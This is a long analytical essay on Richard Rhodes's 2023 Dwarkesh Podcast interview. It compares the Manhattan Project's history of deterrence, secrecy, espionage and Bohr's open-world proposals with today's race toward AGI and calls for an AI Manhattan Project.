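# Richard Rhodes on the Dwarkesh Podcast: the Manhattan Project and the race to AGI

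## What did Rhodes and Patel say about AI?

Richard Rhodes is an American historian whose Pulitzer Prize-winning book *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* (1986) covers nuclear physics from its beginnings in the early twentieth century to the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. In the 2020s the book found new readers among people who build artificial intelligence, and some of them recommended it to Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts the Dwarkesh Podcast, a series of long interviews. Patel released his interview with Rhodes, *Richard Rhodes — The making of the atomic bomb*, on 23 May 2023. It lasts two hours and 37 minutes. They discuss AI in a chapter of about six minutes and in a shorter exchange near the start.

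The physics behind the talk is fairly simple. A uranium nucleus is barely stable. Rhodes pictures it as a balloon full of water, in which a strong force holds together protons that repel one another. When a neutron falls in, the balloon can wobble into a dumbbell shape and come apart. This splitting is fission. It releases energy and also two or three neutrons, which can split further nuclei. If every fission sets off two more, the count goes 1, 2, 4, 8, and after about 80 generations of this chain reaction, Rhodes says, the explosion is big enough to destroy a city. (Eighty doublings come to about 10^24 split nuclei, the number of atoms in roughly half a kilogram of uranium.)

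Only the rare isotope uranium-235, about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium, sustains the chain reaction. A bomb therefore needs uranium enriched to around 90 per cent U-235, or plutonium, which reactors produce. The Manhattan Project was the secret US-led wartime programme, with British and Canadian partners, that made both materials and built the first atomic bombs. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that can do the full range of cognitive work that people can. Patel calls it "human level intelligence" in the interview.

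### The AI passages

About 15 minutes in, Patel told Rhodes that the book had become "a cult classic in AI", which Rhodes had not known. Patel explained that the early chapters, in which a handful of physicists notice a few strange hints, reminded AI researchers of their own field. One such hint in AI was deep learning, the training of many-layered networks on examples. Patel compared the discovery that a network can learn almost any function with the moment in 1933 when the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction.

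Researchers had also found scaling laws, which describe how a language model's error in predicting the next word falls along a smooth curve as they increase the model's size, its training text and the compute (chips and computing time) used to train it. The curve is roughly a power law, so each tenfold increase in compute cuts the error by about the same fraction. Patel said that people in AI extend this curve by another two orders of magnitude and arrive at something that looks like human-level intelligence. He guessed that they saw themselves as being around page 400 of the book.

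The comparison is loose in one important way, because physicists in 1939 knew the mechanism behind a chain reaction. They could measure how many neutrons each fission released and work out whether the reaction would run away. A scaling law is a curve fitted to past training runs, and it forecasts a model's error in predicting text. Predicting human-level intelligence from that takes a further judgment, which may well be sound but isn't based on the kind of measurement and calculation the physicists could do.

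When Patel returned to AI, near the two-hour mark, he called Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, "the Szilard of AI" because, he said, Sutskever had seen ten years earlier that scaling up would lead to human-level systems. Patel described him as the first person to train a neural network called ImageNet, which is actually a collection of labelled photographs. The network was AlexNet, which Sutskever built in 2012 with Alex Krizhevsky and Geoffrey Hinton. Its success at recognising those photographs won much of the field over to deep learning.

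Rhodes replied that AI would be "at least as transformative as nuclear weapons and nuclear energy". He said it was frightening a lot of people, while a lot of others refused to face it. He said laws were certainly needed and had had some success with nuclear weapons, but that people had no idea what was coming. This is nearly all he said directly about AI, fewer than a hundred words, and he gave no argument for it. He had learned less than two hours earlier that AI researchers read him, so it seems fair to treat the remark as only a well-informed first reaction.

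Patel asked Rhodes why some physicists had predicted the bomb almost to the year while others thought it impossible. Patel believed that Enrico Fermi had ruled out separating U-235, although the best-known doubt of this kind came from the Danish physicist Niels Bohr, who thought it would mean turning a whole country into a factory. Rhodes answered that the physicists he had known cared little for history or the future and were interested in the present, "where the cutting edge is". He suggested that scientists might not be the best people to ask for predictions, and mentioned science-fiction writers as an exception to the general lack of interest.

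His own stories only partly support this. He told Patel that Robert Oppenheimer, who later directed the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, had a rough drawing of a bomb on his blackboard within a week of the news of fission reaching Berkeley. In 1940, before the Manhattan Project existed, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Britain, worked out that a bomb was feasible and that the only protection would be the threat of retaliating with another, which became the strategy of the Cold War. Their numbers were less accurate: they thought a bomb would need about a pound of U-235, but Rhodes puts the real figure at about 125 pounds. He also said they expected the separation plant to cost no more than a battleship, but the plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, cost more than ten times that.

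The bad forecasts tend to come from people who had no mechanism to reason from. In another podcast interview, *Richard Rhodes — The Making of the Atomic Bomb*, Rhodes told Joseph Walker that Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist in Britain, dismissed useful energy from the nucleus as "moonshine". Rutherford and his colleagues imagined the nucleus as a hard little cannonball. Szilard had already read H. G. Wells's novel about atomic war when he saw Rutherford's remark in a newspaper, which counts in favour of science-fiction writers as forecasters. Windows on Theory's *Reflections on “Making the Atomic Bomb”* (2023) opens with an April 1942 letter to Stalin from the Soviet physicist Georgi Flerov. Flerov reported that the main argument against uranium was that success would be too good to be true, since nature seldom favours man. So a better answer to Patel's question might be that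 physicists forecast well once they could calculate, but badly when they relied on a feeling for what nature allows. This rests on a few remembered cases, though, and striking cases are more likely to be remembered.

### Unintended consequences

Rhodes made his main connection between the bomb and AI just before the AI chapter. He said he had been thinking "over and over again" about Patel's question on AI, and saw it as part of a larger story about unintended consequences, a phrase that might be the title of his next book. Every government that worked on the bomb expected it to increase national power. In his view, it limited that power, because two states with such weapons could no longer fight a large war against each other without destroying themselves.

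His evidence is the number of people who die in wars each year. He says the number rose almost exponentially from the eighteenth century until 1943, when 15 million people died in the fighting and the Holocaust. After the war it fell to one or two million a year and has stayed there. He compares this with smoking, which he says kills six or seven million. He gave Walker much the same figures and said he could see nothing that explained the change as well as nuclear deterrence (preventing an attack by threatening unacceptable retaliation), though he had just called deterrence "not a very strong theory". He seems to credit something cruder than the theory, the plain fear of being destroyed.

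The fall in deaths after 1945 is very weak evidence, since deaths fall whenever a world war ends, as they did after 1918. The absence of a new peak since then needs explaining. Eighty years is a long time, but Europe went from 1815 to 1914 without a general war, and it had no nuclear weapons. Other things also changed in 1945. The Allies occupied Germany and Japan, and American troops stayed in Europe. Nobody could retaliate in kind until the Soviet Union tested a bomb four years later. But Rhodes undersells his case in one respect. The world's population has more than tripled since 1945, so a flat death total means that the risk to any one person has dropped by more than two-thirds.

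Vietnam is probably better evidence than the graph. Rhodes pointed out to Patel that the United States accepted defeat there without using its nuclear weapons. A nuclear state lost to a country that had no bomb, which shows the limit on power clearly. Rhodes says the reason for holding back was always that a major nuclear power stood behind the smaller enemy. "Always" is too strong, since leaders also had moral and diplomatic reasons, but the fear of a wider war was real.

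Patel asked Rhodes for the odds of a nuclear weapon being used in an attack in the next 50 years. Rhodes declined to give an exact number but said they were "probably higher than 10%". He also described a simulation in which India and Pakistan each explode 50 Hiroshima-sized bombs over the other's cities. In the simulation, about 20 million people die at once, and up to two billion starve in the following years because smoke from the burning cities dims the sun and crops fail.

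These figures allow a rough check on the bargain. The Second World War killed about 70 million people. Suppose the bomb prevents one war of that size every 50 years. If a regional nuclear war would kill two billion people, a 3.5 per cent chance of one in the same 50 years is enough to cancel the whole gain. This does not refute Rhodes, because his 10 per cent covers any use, including a single bomb, and two billion is the top of the range. But one would also expect decades of low death figures from a bad bargain, until a nuclear war happened.

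Rhodes raised the most awkward objection himself. India and Pakistan fought a border conflict in 1999, a year after both had tested nuclear weapons. By his account, Pakistan reasoned that a nuclear arsenal lets a country wage conventional war because the other side will not dare to escalate. He thinks Vladimir Putin has picked up the same idea and is using it in Ukraine. Rhodes calls this new and terrifying, but Cold War strategists already worried that nuclear stability would make smaller wars safer to start. Patel also reminded him that the United States had once used the nuclear threat to make up for its weaker ground forces in Europe. If anything, this history strengthens the objection, because the bomb has sometimes made nuclear states feel freer to act against other countries, even as it has limited what they do to each other.

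Rhodes never said what the unintended consequence of AI would be, and neither he nor Patel predicted that AI would restrain governments as the bomb did. That restraint depended on everybody knowing what the weapon would do and on the victim being able to strike back. A government with a lead in AI might gain a lot economically or militarily without facing a comparable restraint. The history of the bomb applies more easily as a warning to the people building AI, because the bomb's builders were wrong about who would gain power.

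### The book's readers

Two months after the episode, Charlie Warzel reported in The Atlantic that a generation of AI researchers treated the book like a Bible. In the summer of 2026, Cory Weinberg visited Rhodes, who was 89, for The Information and described the book as essential reading at the AI company Anthropic. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, counts the book among his favourites and identifies with Szilard, who first conceived of the chain reaction and then campaigned to keep it under human control. Anthropic's book club ordered 100 copies, and Rhodes travelled to San Francisco in late 2025 to speak to the club.

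His remarks to them were calmer than those he made in 2023. AI gave him a sense of déjà vu. He first noticed the "moral panic", the feeling that a new technology will destroy the world, which he said had come up with every new technology. Preachers in seventeenth-century Britain called coal the devil's excrement, and people protested against the motor car. He thinks society slowly surrounds each new technology with legal, moral and cultural controls until it becomes "a human artifact". Amodei, by contrast, puts the chance that AI goes "really, really badly" at 25 per cent. Rhodes is now writing a comic novel in which robots take over the world and prove too stupid for the children who are left.

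The two positions are not completely opposed, since Rhodes ended the interview with Patel by saying that the telephone and television had dark sides too and that people must learn to handle dark sides better. But the history of coal is not reassuring, because Britain did not pass its Clean Air Act until 1956, some three centuries after those sermons and four years after a single London smog killed thousands of people. Controlling a technology slowly works if a society can survive its mistakes in the meantime, and Rhodes's own account of nuclear war describes one it might not survive.

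Some readers who work on AI policy think their colleagues should read a different Rhodes book, or focus on a different part of the one they chose. *Notes on nukes, IR, and AI from Arsenals of Folly*, a post by someone in AI governance, says developers enjoy the science and engineering but calls the last few chapters the most powerful, where scientists and officials begin to face what the weapon means for world politics. *Notes on Dark Sun* recommends Rhodes's sequel about the hydrogen bomb. In that book, the technology already exists, the United States is scaling it up against a communist rival, secrets leak from the leading laboratory, and computing is a bottleneck.

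The historian Barton Hacker made a deeper complaint in the American Historical Review in 1990. He admired the storytelling but thought the book lacked sustained attention to the institutions that shaped events. Grants and Nobel Prizes appear just when a scientist needs one, as if they came about naturally. The book often reduces the Manhattan Project to a physicist arguing with a soldier, though the project "rivaled in size the prewar American automobile industry". It also gives many more pages to experiments than to production plants.

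Rhodes knows about the plants. His preface to the anniversary edition, as quoted in The Frumious Consortium's *The Making of the Atomic Bomb by Richard Rhodes, Pt. 2* (2021), begins with the reactors at Hanford, Washington, and the half-mile-long enrichment factory at Oak Ridge. He told Patel that people wrongly think the bomb happened at Los Alamos, when the hard part was getting the material. Hacker's point is about proportion, and the spending supports it. Of the roughly two billion dollars the project had spent by the end of 1945, more than four-fifths went to Oak Ridge and Hanford and about 4 per cent to Los Alamos.

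Someone at an AI company who reads the book for its physicists may therefore overestimate how much the scientists decided. The interview came closest to an industrial comparison when Patel likened a friend at an AI company to the specialists who ran the isotope separators. The friend is in great demand for his rare skill at making GPUs, the chips that train models, run efficiently. Patel and Rhodes did not discuss who pays for the chips, who supplies the electricity or who can order the work to stop. Rhodes did touch on ownership when Patel asked about people calling for "a Manhattan project" for various goals. He thought the phrase was mostly misplaced. In the 1940s, he said, the basic science was already in hand, and nobody was founding a startup with investors' money. It was a secret government project, and the army engineer who ran it, General Leslie Groves, had concrete poured at Oak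 Ridge before anyone knew what machines would stand on it. Edward Teller later recalled that when Bohr saw the results, Bohr said he had been right all along, since the Americans had turned their country into a factory.

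## Was there a race, and did secrecy help?

Wartime money and fear drove the Manhattan Project, and early in the interview Patel asked whether anybody would have built the bomb without the Second World War. Rhodes said he had wondered about this for years and had come to think the bomb was "essentially inevitable", though the work might have gone more slowly in peacetime.

His case rests on how public the physics was. Chemists in Berlin discovered fission in December 1938, and journals and newspapers around the world soon reported it. Any good physicist could then work out what a chain reaction might do. Scientists in France, the Soviet Union, Britain, the United States and Japan all began thinking about a bomb. In Rhodes's view the war only affected how fast the work went. The Allies knew that Germans had found fission first, and they had no spies who could report what Germany was doing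 with it.

The philosopher Toby Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, shows how obvious the idea of a neutron chain reaction became after the discovery of fission. In the six years before the news of fission, only Szilard and the Soviet physicist Lev Landau had thought of it. Once the news was out, Fermi, Oppenheimer and Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris each thought of it within about a week. Szilard tried to keep the others quiet, but in April 1939 Joliot-Curie's team published a measurement showing that fission released enough neutrons for a chain reaction. By the end of that month, German officials had held a secret meeting and started a project in the war office.

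Building a bomb takes much more than having the idea, though. Five major powers worked on one during the war, and only the American programme succeeded. The countries that built one later already knew it would work, and several wanted one because a rival had it. Their success is therefore poor evidence of what would have happened if nobody had gone first. Rhodes is surely right about the idea and probably right about the weapon, but the evidence for the weapon is weaker.

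### The case for a deterrent

The argument for hurrying dates from March 1940. Earlier discussions had seemed to rule out a uranium bomb, but Frisch and Peierls (1940), in *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*, pointed out that everyone had overlooked the possibility of using a lump of nearly pure U-235. They wrote that no structure could withstand such a bomb, and that wind would spread its radioactivity and kill civilians, which might make it unsuitable for Britain to use. They had no evidence of a German bomb, but the relevant physics had all been published, so they thought Germany might well be building one. If it was, shelters would be useless and the best reply would be a counter-threat with a similar bomb. Separating the uranium would take months at best, so they argued that Britain had to start at once, even if it never meant to attack with the weapon.

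This argument depends only on the possibility of a German bomb. That made it strong in 1940 but also hard to abandon, because silence from Germany could never prove that there was no programme. A German physicist could have written the same memorandum about Britain.

Frisch and Peierls suggested looking for a German programme by watching the uranium mines in Czechoslovakia, German purchases of uranium abroad, and the movements of Klaus Clusius, the Munich chemist who had invented the best method of separating isotopes. The Allies did little of this, which Ord finds puzzling because they went to great trouble to sabotage the Norwegian plant that supplied Germany with heavy water, a material used in reactors. The Americans began a serious search for the German programme only as Allied armies advanced through Europe.

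### Why almost nobody left

By the end of 1942, according to the Nuclear Museum's *The Race for the Bomb*, Germany had decided that a bomb project was unlikely to succeed, and it never built the industry for one. British scientists learned by the summer of 1943 that there would be no German bomb. The Federation of American Scientists (1994) says the British made no great effort to alert their American colleagues, and the Americans did not accept what they heard. In late 1944 the Alsos mission, an American intelligence unit following the troops, found papers in Strasbourg that showed conclusively that there would be no German bomb.

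Patel asked why the scientists did not stop. Rhodes said that only one of them did, the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat, who packed up in May 1945 when he heard that Germany had been defeated. Rhodes has the date and the reason wrong. In *Rotblat Account*, Rotblat recalls sailing for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944, more than four months before the surrender. He left because there was no German bomb to deter, and deterring one was the only reason he had accepted for building a bomb.

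His motives may have been more mixed than that. In *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*, the historian Alex Wellerstein (2012) reports an argument by Rotblat's biographer, Andrew Brown, that the project partly pushed Rotblat out. Rotblat had refused to take British or American nationality, and Groves did not want people taking the secrets of the bomb to other countries after the war. James Chadwick, who led the British scientists, had diplomatic reasons to simplify his team. Rotblat also says Groves told a dinner party in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. If so, Rotblat stayed for nine months after hearing it.

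Rotblat asked others why they had stayed. Most often they said they were curious to see whether their calculations were right. Some hoped the bomb would end the war with Japan and save American lives, and some feared for their careers. He thought most had no scruples about the work. Rotblat disagreed with them, and this is his account, but the answer about Japan deserves to be taken seriously because people were still dying in that war. It also shows how far the work had moved from deterrence, since Japan had no bomb to deter and the scientists were now building a weapon to be used.

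Security officers made it harder for anyone to follow Rotblat in leaving. They forbade him to tell his colleagues why he was going, and he agreed to say that he was worried about his wife in Poland. Anyone at Los Alamos who still believed Germany was building a bomb therefore lost a chance to hear that a colleague had stopped believing it.

### Racing an opponent who had stopped

Since 2022 a harsher reading of this history has circulated among people who work on AI risk. On this view the Allies were racing a rival who had dropped out, and the main effect was to bring nuclear weapons forward by perhaps a decade. The United States also overestimated its rival in the late 1950s, when American analysts feared that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of intercontinental missiles. By 1961 they had found four, against about 40 American ones. Proponents of this reading advise anyone tempted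 by a sprint to AGI to make sure there really is a race, to be careful when people insist on secrecy, and to remember that a sprint cannot happen without the experts, who should not give up that power lightly.

The spending figures support part of this. By Ord's account, the United States spent about $15 million on the bomb before September 1942 and $1.8 billion over the next three years, so it spent almost all the money while Germany was losing interest or after it had lost it. The decision to begin is easier to defend, because Germany had a secret project, a leading physicist in Werner Heisenberg and access to Norwegian heavy water. Failing to check on the German project again in 1943 was the worse mistake. The decade is also a guess, since it assumes that no government would have paid for a large programme in peacetime.

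In *Why would anyone build it?*, Roberto Tallarita (2026) searched Rhodes's book for the reasons people gave for building something they knew could destroy civilisation. Two were that discovery cannot be stopped and that the enemy will build the weapon anyway. Chadwick saw in the spring of 1941 that a bomb was inevitable and began taking sleeping pills. He said 28 years later that he had not missed a night since. Governments also came to treat the bomb as a mark of national standing, though this explains the later nuclear states better than it explains Los Alamos. Some people could not believe in the danger even when they had described it themselves, and Tallarita admits to the same disbelief about AI. He expects people to build superintelligence if it is feasible, for some of the same reasons.

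The belief in inevitability matters here because if the bomb is coming anyway, helping to build it seems to do no added harm. James O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, treats the inevitability of superintelligence as a story that technology leaders tell about their own products. He and Tallarita could both be right, since a forecast can come true partly because enough people act on it.

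Even if the bomb was inevitable, much of what mattered, including when the race began, could have gone differently. Fermi's team split uranium in 1934 but thought they had made new elements. If they had understood what they were seeing, the race would have begun four years earlier, in peacetime, when many of the physicists who later fled Europe were still there. The Americans also lost time in 1941, when a British committee reported that a bomb was feasible and the head of the US uranium committee put the report in a file. Little happened until the physicist Mark Oliphant flew to the US to ask about the delay.

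It is harder to say whether a later bomb would have been safer. If it had arrived after Stalin's death in March 1953, governments might have had a better chance of agreeing to control it. In the Windows on Theory essay, the computer scientist Boaz Barak thinks that without the Manhattan Project, several countries would have built the bomb at about the same time, several years later. He doesn't know whether that would have been better. Without Hiroshima, those countries would also not have seen what the bomb does to a city. Barak expects AI to go from impossible to inevitable in the same way as costs fall, and doubts that pauses would matter in the long run. But he says how people use a technology is not inevitable and depends partly on who has it first and how prepared they are.

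### What secrecy hid, and from whom

Groves ran the project by compartmentalization, the rule that each worker learns only what their own job requires. Rhodes gives the example of the women at Oak Ridge who operated the magnetic machines that separated uranium. They sat at a dial and kept an arrow within a certain range, and became very good at it without knowing what they were making.

Oppenheimer argued that scientists could not work like this. Rhodes paraphrases him as saying that science runs on "gift exchange", in which one person publishes a result and somebody else uses it to get a little further. If people can't talk, those who need a discovery never learn that someone in another room has made it. Groves reluctantly allowed open discussion inside Los Alamos, on condition that the whole laboratory sat behind barbed wire in a remote place. Truthout's *Thoughts on Making the Bomb* says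 the bomb would have taken longer if Groves had got his way.

Compartmentalization could also be dangerous. Richard Feynman, then a physicist at Los Alamos, described in his talk *Los Alamos from Below* how staff at Oak Ridge stored uranium solution without knowing that too much in one place could start a chain reaction. The army did not want them to know what the material was for. Oppenheimer had Feynman say that Los Alamos could not take responsibility for the Oak Ridge plant's safety unless the staff there understood the danger. An AI company that hides a model's abilities from its safety staff would run a similar risk.

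Rhodes finds it remarkable that 600,000 people worked on the bomb and "the secret never got out". It was kept from the American public, and Harry Truman got a full briefing only after he became president in April 1945. But Stalin had known about the project for years by then. Wellerstein (2015), in *Why spy?*, notes that Groves's security forces tapped phones and opened letters but did not catch a single spy at Los Alamos.

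Secrecy itself could reveal information. Patel mentioned that the Soviets noticed when leading American scientists stopped publishing. Ord dates this to 1940, but the best-known case came in early 1942, when Flerov went to a library to look for responses to his own work on fission. He found none, noticed that the famous scientists no longer appeared in the journals, and wrote to Stalin. In 1945 the US government released the Smyth Report, an official account of the project meant to establish what scientists could now discuss. The first version contained a sentence about reactor poisoning, in which by-products of fission stop the chain reaction, but officials cut it from the second. The Soviets compared the two versions line by line and learned from the deletion that the problem was important.

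Germany was the main target of the secrecy, but Wellerstein (2013) warns in *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?* that Germany's failure to build a bomb is not strong evidence that the secrecy worked. The best evidence that it did involves graphite, which slows neutrons in a reactor, allowing it to produce plutonium from natural uranium. German physicists measured graphite wrongly and gave up on it, while Szilard persuaded Fermi not to publish the correct American result. But Soviet physicists published a correct result in *Physical Review* in 1940, and the Germans seem to have missed it. So even in this case, the Germans' inattention may have mattered more than Allied secrecy.

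### How much time did the spies save?

Patel asked how much longer the Soviet Union would have needed to build a bomb without its spies. Rhodes said, "Probably not any longer." He had interviewed Soviet bomb scientists after the country collapsed, and they told him that by 1947 they had designed a bomb with half the weight and twice the yield of the American plutonium bomb. Lavrentiy Beria, the secret police chief who oversaw the project, insisted on a copy of the American bomb because he knew it worked. The scientists built the copy first because they feared for their families.

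Rhodes's own books suggest otherwise. Barak reports Rhodes's estimate that knowing details such as reactor poisoning and the implosion mechanism probably sped up the Soviet project by two years. Ord finds the same figure in Rhodes's *Dark Sun*, but says it is based mainly on knowledge of plutonium, which the Soviets got from spies in March 1943 and could otherwise have got from the Smyth Report in August 1945. Ord says the usual estimate is one to two years, and the Federation of American Scientists also mentions about two.

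The 1947 design does not support the answer Rhodes gave Patel. The scientists who drew it had already seen detailed plans of the American bomb, so nobody knows what they would have designed unaided, or when. Design was not the slowest step either. In 1943 Soviet physicists still thought a reactor would need enriched uranium, until they learned otherwise from stolen information. Rhodes's witnesses also had reason to play down the spies' contribution. The KGB had reason to exaggerate it, since it published some of the stolen material after the Soviet collapse to advertise its services.

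Still, two years may be too high. The Soviet project in 1943 had about 20 scientists and very little uranium. Its director, Igor Kurchatov, could not tell his colleagues where his information came from, so he presented it in seminars as promising ideas, according to a summary of the historian David Holloway's work by the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995). Soviet leaders felt no urgency even on the eve of the first American test. The information saved less time while hardly anybody was building a bomb. An estimate nearer one year seems reasonable, but zero seems too low.

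Hiroshima finally moved Stalin to act. Ord counts a single bit of information, that a bomb was possible, among the most important secrets, because knowing it assured a government that a huge investment would succeed. The United States revealed that secret by using the weapon. Its experts then overestimated their lead. Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* describes a 1946 estimate that the Soviets would need until about 1951 to build a bomb, and quotes the physicist Arthur Compton saying in 1948 that he would not be surprised if it took until 1970. The Soviets tested one in August 1949.

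Ord concludes that AI companies have to work on safety and control while they build more powerful systems, rather than leaving that work until just before they reach general intelligence, as some people propose. He expects that even a company as secure as Los Alamos would lose its key ideas within about two months to two years. Rivals would then be close behind, leaving almost no time for late safety work. Soviet espionage was unusually good, as he admits, and one case is not enough to establish the range. But the best Chinese models that anyone can download are now only some months behind the leading American ones, which is consistent with his estimate.

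### Catching up by distillation

An AI developer can also catch up without stealing a design. In distillation, a developer sends a strong model a very large number of questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. The developer never sees the strong model's code or its weights, the numbers that store what the model has learned. A company that sells access to an AI model gives its rivals a possible training example with every answer, which adds up to far more than the one bit of information other governments got from Hiroshima.

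Outsiders can't easily judge how far distillation can take a rival. It probably can't close a gap by itself, because the rival still needs skilled engineers and many chips. But guarding a model's weights doesn't prevent distillation. A company can limit suspicious accounts or keep its best model to itself. If it keeps the model to itself, outsiders can no longer tell how far ahead it is.

### A Manhattan Project for AGI

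In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Rebecca Gibbons (2026) counts this among the nuclear analogies she thinks are misdirecting AI policy. In February 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". His department later used social media to call for a new Manhattan Project, which Common Dreams' *No, We Don’t Need a New Manhattan Project for AI* attacked as a revival of an arms race driven by fear and secrecy. In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up scientific research with AI, and compared its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project.

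Neither the commission's proposal nor today's AI industry is much like the project Groves ran. The commission wanted long-term government contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and priority for their supplies. Private companies still build the leading models and sell access to them.

Rhodes objected to the phrase because the basic science was already in hand in the 1940s, and he cited Oppenheimer's joke that nobody did any between 1939 and 1945. That slightly overstates how much was known. As Barak points out, when the government approved the project nobody had yet demonstrated a chain reaction, and the world's supply of separated U-235 and plutonium was tiny. But physicists could predict roughly how plutonium would behave before anyone had made any, whereas AI researchers can't make such firm predictions from scaling laws. They have methods that keep producing more capable models,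 and a crash programme could push those methods further. The science of controlling the models is much less developed, and money and haste would probably help it less.

The commission's proposal also assumes a race, but the German precedent applies only in part. Frisch and Peierls had to imagine a German programme, whereas Chinese companies publish their models, so it is clear that there are competitors. It is much harder to tell which models a company is holding back, or whether the Chinese government is planning a crash programme of its own. A declared American race to AGI, which Chinese officials could read about in a report to Congress, would give the government a reason to start one.

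## Could Bohr's open world have prevented the nuclear arms race?

Niels Bohr tried to prevent a secret arms race while the first bombs were still being built. He wanted states to give up secrecy so that none of them would have to fear a hidden weapons programme, and he later called this an open world. When Patel asked who was the wisest leader of the nuclear age, Rhodes praised Oppenheimer's advice to the government after the war, then said he was drawn more and more to Bohr. Rhodes described the American control plan of 1946, which grew partly out of Bohr's ideas, as "the answer to the whole thing".

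### Bohr's appeals to Churchill and Roosevelt

Early in 1943, Bohr turned down an invitation to work in Britain because he did not think anyone could build a bomb during the war, as Finn Aaserud (2006) recounts in *Niels Bohr's mission for an 'open world'*. Bohr escaped from occupied Denmark that autumn. In London he learned how far the Allies had got and saw at once that a bomb might be only months away. After some weeks at Los Alamos, he began to press for talks with the Soviet Union.

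Bohr's *Open Letter to the United Nations* (1950) includes long extracts from his July 1944 memorandum to Roosevelt. He argued that other countries would be able to build a bomb too, because the project, though immense, had turned out smaller than people might have expected, and physicists kept finding easier ways to make the explosive material. The United States would therefore lose its lead, and the danger from nuclear rivalry would be permanent. Because an ordinary treaty could not remove that danger, governments would have to show one another their industry and military preparations. Bohr thought they would do so only in return for a guarantee of common security.

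He also thought the offer had to come early, before anyone had used the bomb and preferably before it was ready. In a second memorandum, in March 1945, he warned that a late approach would look like "an attempt at coercion", which no great nation would accept. An early approach would also test the other side's sincerity, which governments could judge only by discussing what each would concede. As a modest first step, the Allies would ask the Soviet Union how it would respond if the well-known prospects of atomic physics came true.

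Bohr was much vaguer about how the system would work. In 1945 he wrote that every major industrial and military enterprise would have to be open to international control, and he suggested a standing committee of experts. He did not explain what the guarantee of security would be, though it was meant to persuade governments to open their factories.

Churchill saw Bohr on 16 May 1944, three weeks before D-Day. The president of the Royal Society had worried that Bohr's "inarticulate whisper" would keep him from getting his point across, and Churchill hardly let him explain himself. Roosevelt was far warmer on 26 August and promised to raise the matter with Churchill. When the two leaders met in September, they rejected the idea of telling the world about the bomb. Their agreement, printed as *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (Tube Alloys was the British code name for the project),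 also called for enquiries into Bohr to make sure he leaked nothing to the Russians. Churchill wrote to his science adviser that Bohr was "very near the edge of mortal crimes".

They were suspicious because the Soviet physicist Peter Kapitza had invited Bohr to Moscow, and because Bohr had discussed the bomb with Felix Frankfurter, a Supreme Court justice who had no clearance. But Bohr had written his reply to Kapitza with the British secret service. Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime research, reported in *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944) that he and even Groves saw little danger of Bohr being indiscreet.

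Roosevelt may never have agreed with Bohr. In *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), a study of early attempts to control the bomb, Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe note that Roosevelt had a reputation for not disagreeing with people to their faces. They think Bohr's main effect on him was to make him wonder whether Bohr was a security risk.

### Openness first

Bohr kept pressing for openness after the war, but he now wanted it to come first. In 1944 he had proposed it as part of a deal to control the bomb. By 1948 the control talks were failing, and he urged the US secretary of state, George Marshall, to offer mutual openness immediately, as a separate issue. He made the same case in his open letter of June 1950. When campaigners asked him to join the Stockholm appeal to abolish nuclear weapons, he refused because it did not start from a full exchange of information.

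Bohr argued that the offer would do good even if the Soviet Union turned it down, because a government that refused would be admitting that its cause could not bear inspection. But a refusal embarrasses a government only if people hear about it. The letter was first published in Russian 35 years after Bohr wrote it, according to Suvorov (1985) in *On the publication of Niels Bohr's "Open Letter to the United Nations"*, so Stalin could refuse with very little embarrassment at home. Bohr acknowledged that openness would demand more of closed societies than of open ones, and he asked other countries to help them adjust. I doubt such help would have persuaded Stalin.

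### What the 1946 plan proposed

Rhodes says that Bohr and the physicist Isidor Rabi taught Oppenheimer the ideas behind the American plan. Oppenheimer's 1964 essay for the New York Review of Books supports the part about Bohr. In it, he recalled Bohr insisting that nobody could control atomic energy effectively without "a very open world".

In January 1946 the secretary of state, James Byrnes, set up a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson. The committee relied on a panel of consultants that included Oppenheimer and David Lilienthal, a former head of the Tennessee Valley Authority. Oppenheimer taught the others the physics, and in March they produced the *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal plan.

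As Rhodes describes the plan, every country would run its own nuclear industry, and inspectors could visit whenever they wanted. If one country secretly began to build a bomb, the next inspection would reveal it. The others would try diplomacy and then, if necessary, conventional war. If that failed too, they would build bombs of their own. Rhodes thinks they would have six months or a year to do all this if no bombs existed at the start. He calls the arrangement deterrence without weapons, because governments would hold back knowing that everyone else could rearm.

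In *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, the consultants concluded unanimously that inspection alone offered no prospect of security. Much of the work needed to build a bomb is also needed to build a power station, so inspectors would have to judge what a country intended to do with its material. A single diffusion plant for enriching uranium would need about 300 inspectors, who would have to check individuals as well as instruments. Good scientists would not want such dreary work. Inspectors who did no research would also fall behind, and they could not look for a process they had never heard of.

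The consultants therefore wanted to take the dangerous work away from governments. An international Atomic Development Authority would own the uranium and thorium, run the mines, enrichment plants and plutonium reactors, and do all the research on atomic explosives. Countries could still do other research and run safer reactors under licence. This would make cheating much easier to recognise. If a government opened a uranium mine, that would be illegal whatever the uranium was for, so the mine itself would be a "red light".

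Bohr had been more hopeful about inspection. He wrote in 1945 that the special nature of the work should make control effective if inspectors had a guaranteed right of supervision. Rhodes's version is therefore closer to Bohr's view than to the plan Rhodes was describing.

The consultants expected the authority to supply reactors with "denatured" fuel, which they thought a country would need two or three years to turn into a small number of bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that such denaturing is not technically possible. The line between safe and dangerous reactors was therefore less secure than the plan required, and the authority would have had to run more of the industry or accept more risk.

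### Would there be enough warning?

Patel objected that Rhodes's sequence was too slow. The Second World War took five years or more, so a country might finish its bomb while the others were still negotiating or fighting. The others would have dismantled their own weapons and would only then be starting to rebuild them.

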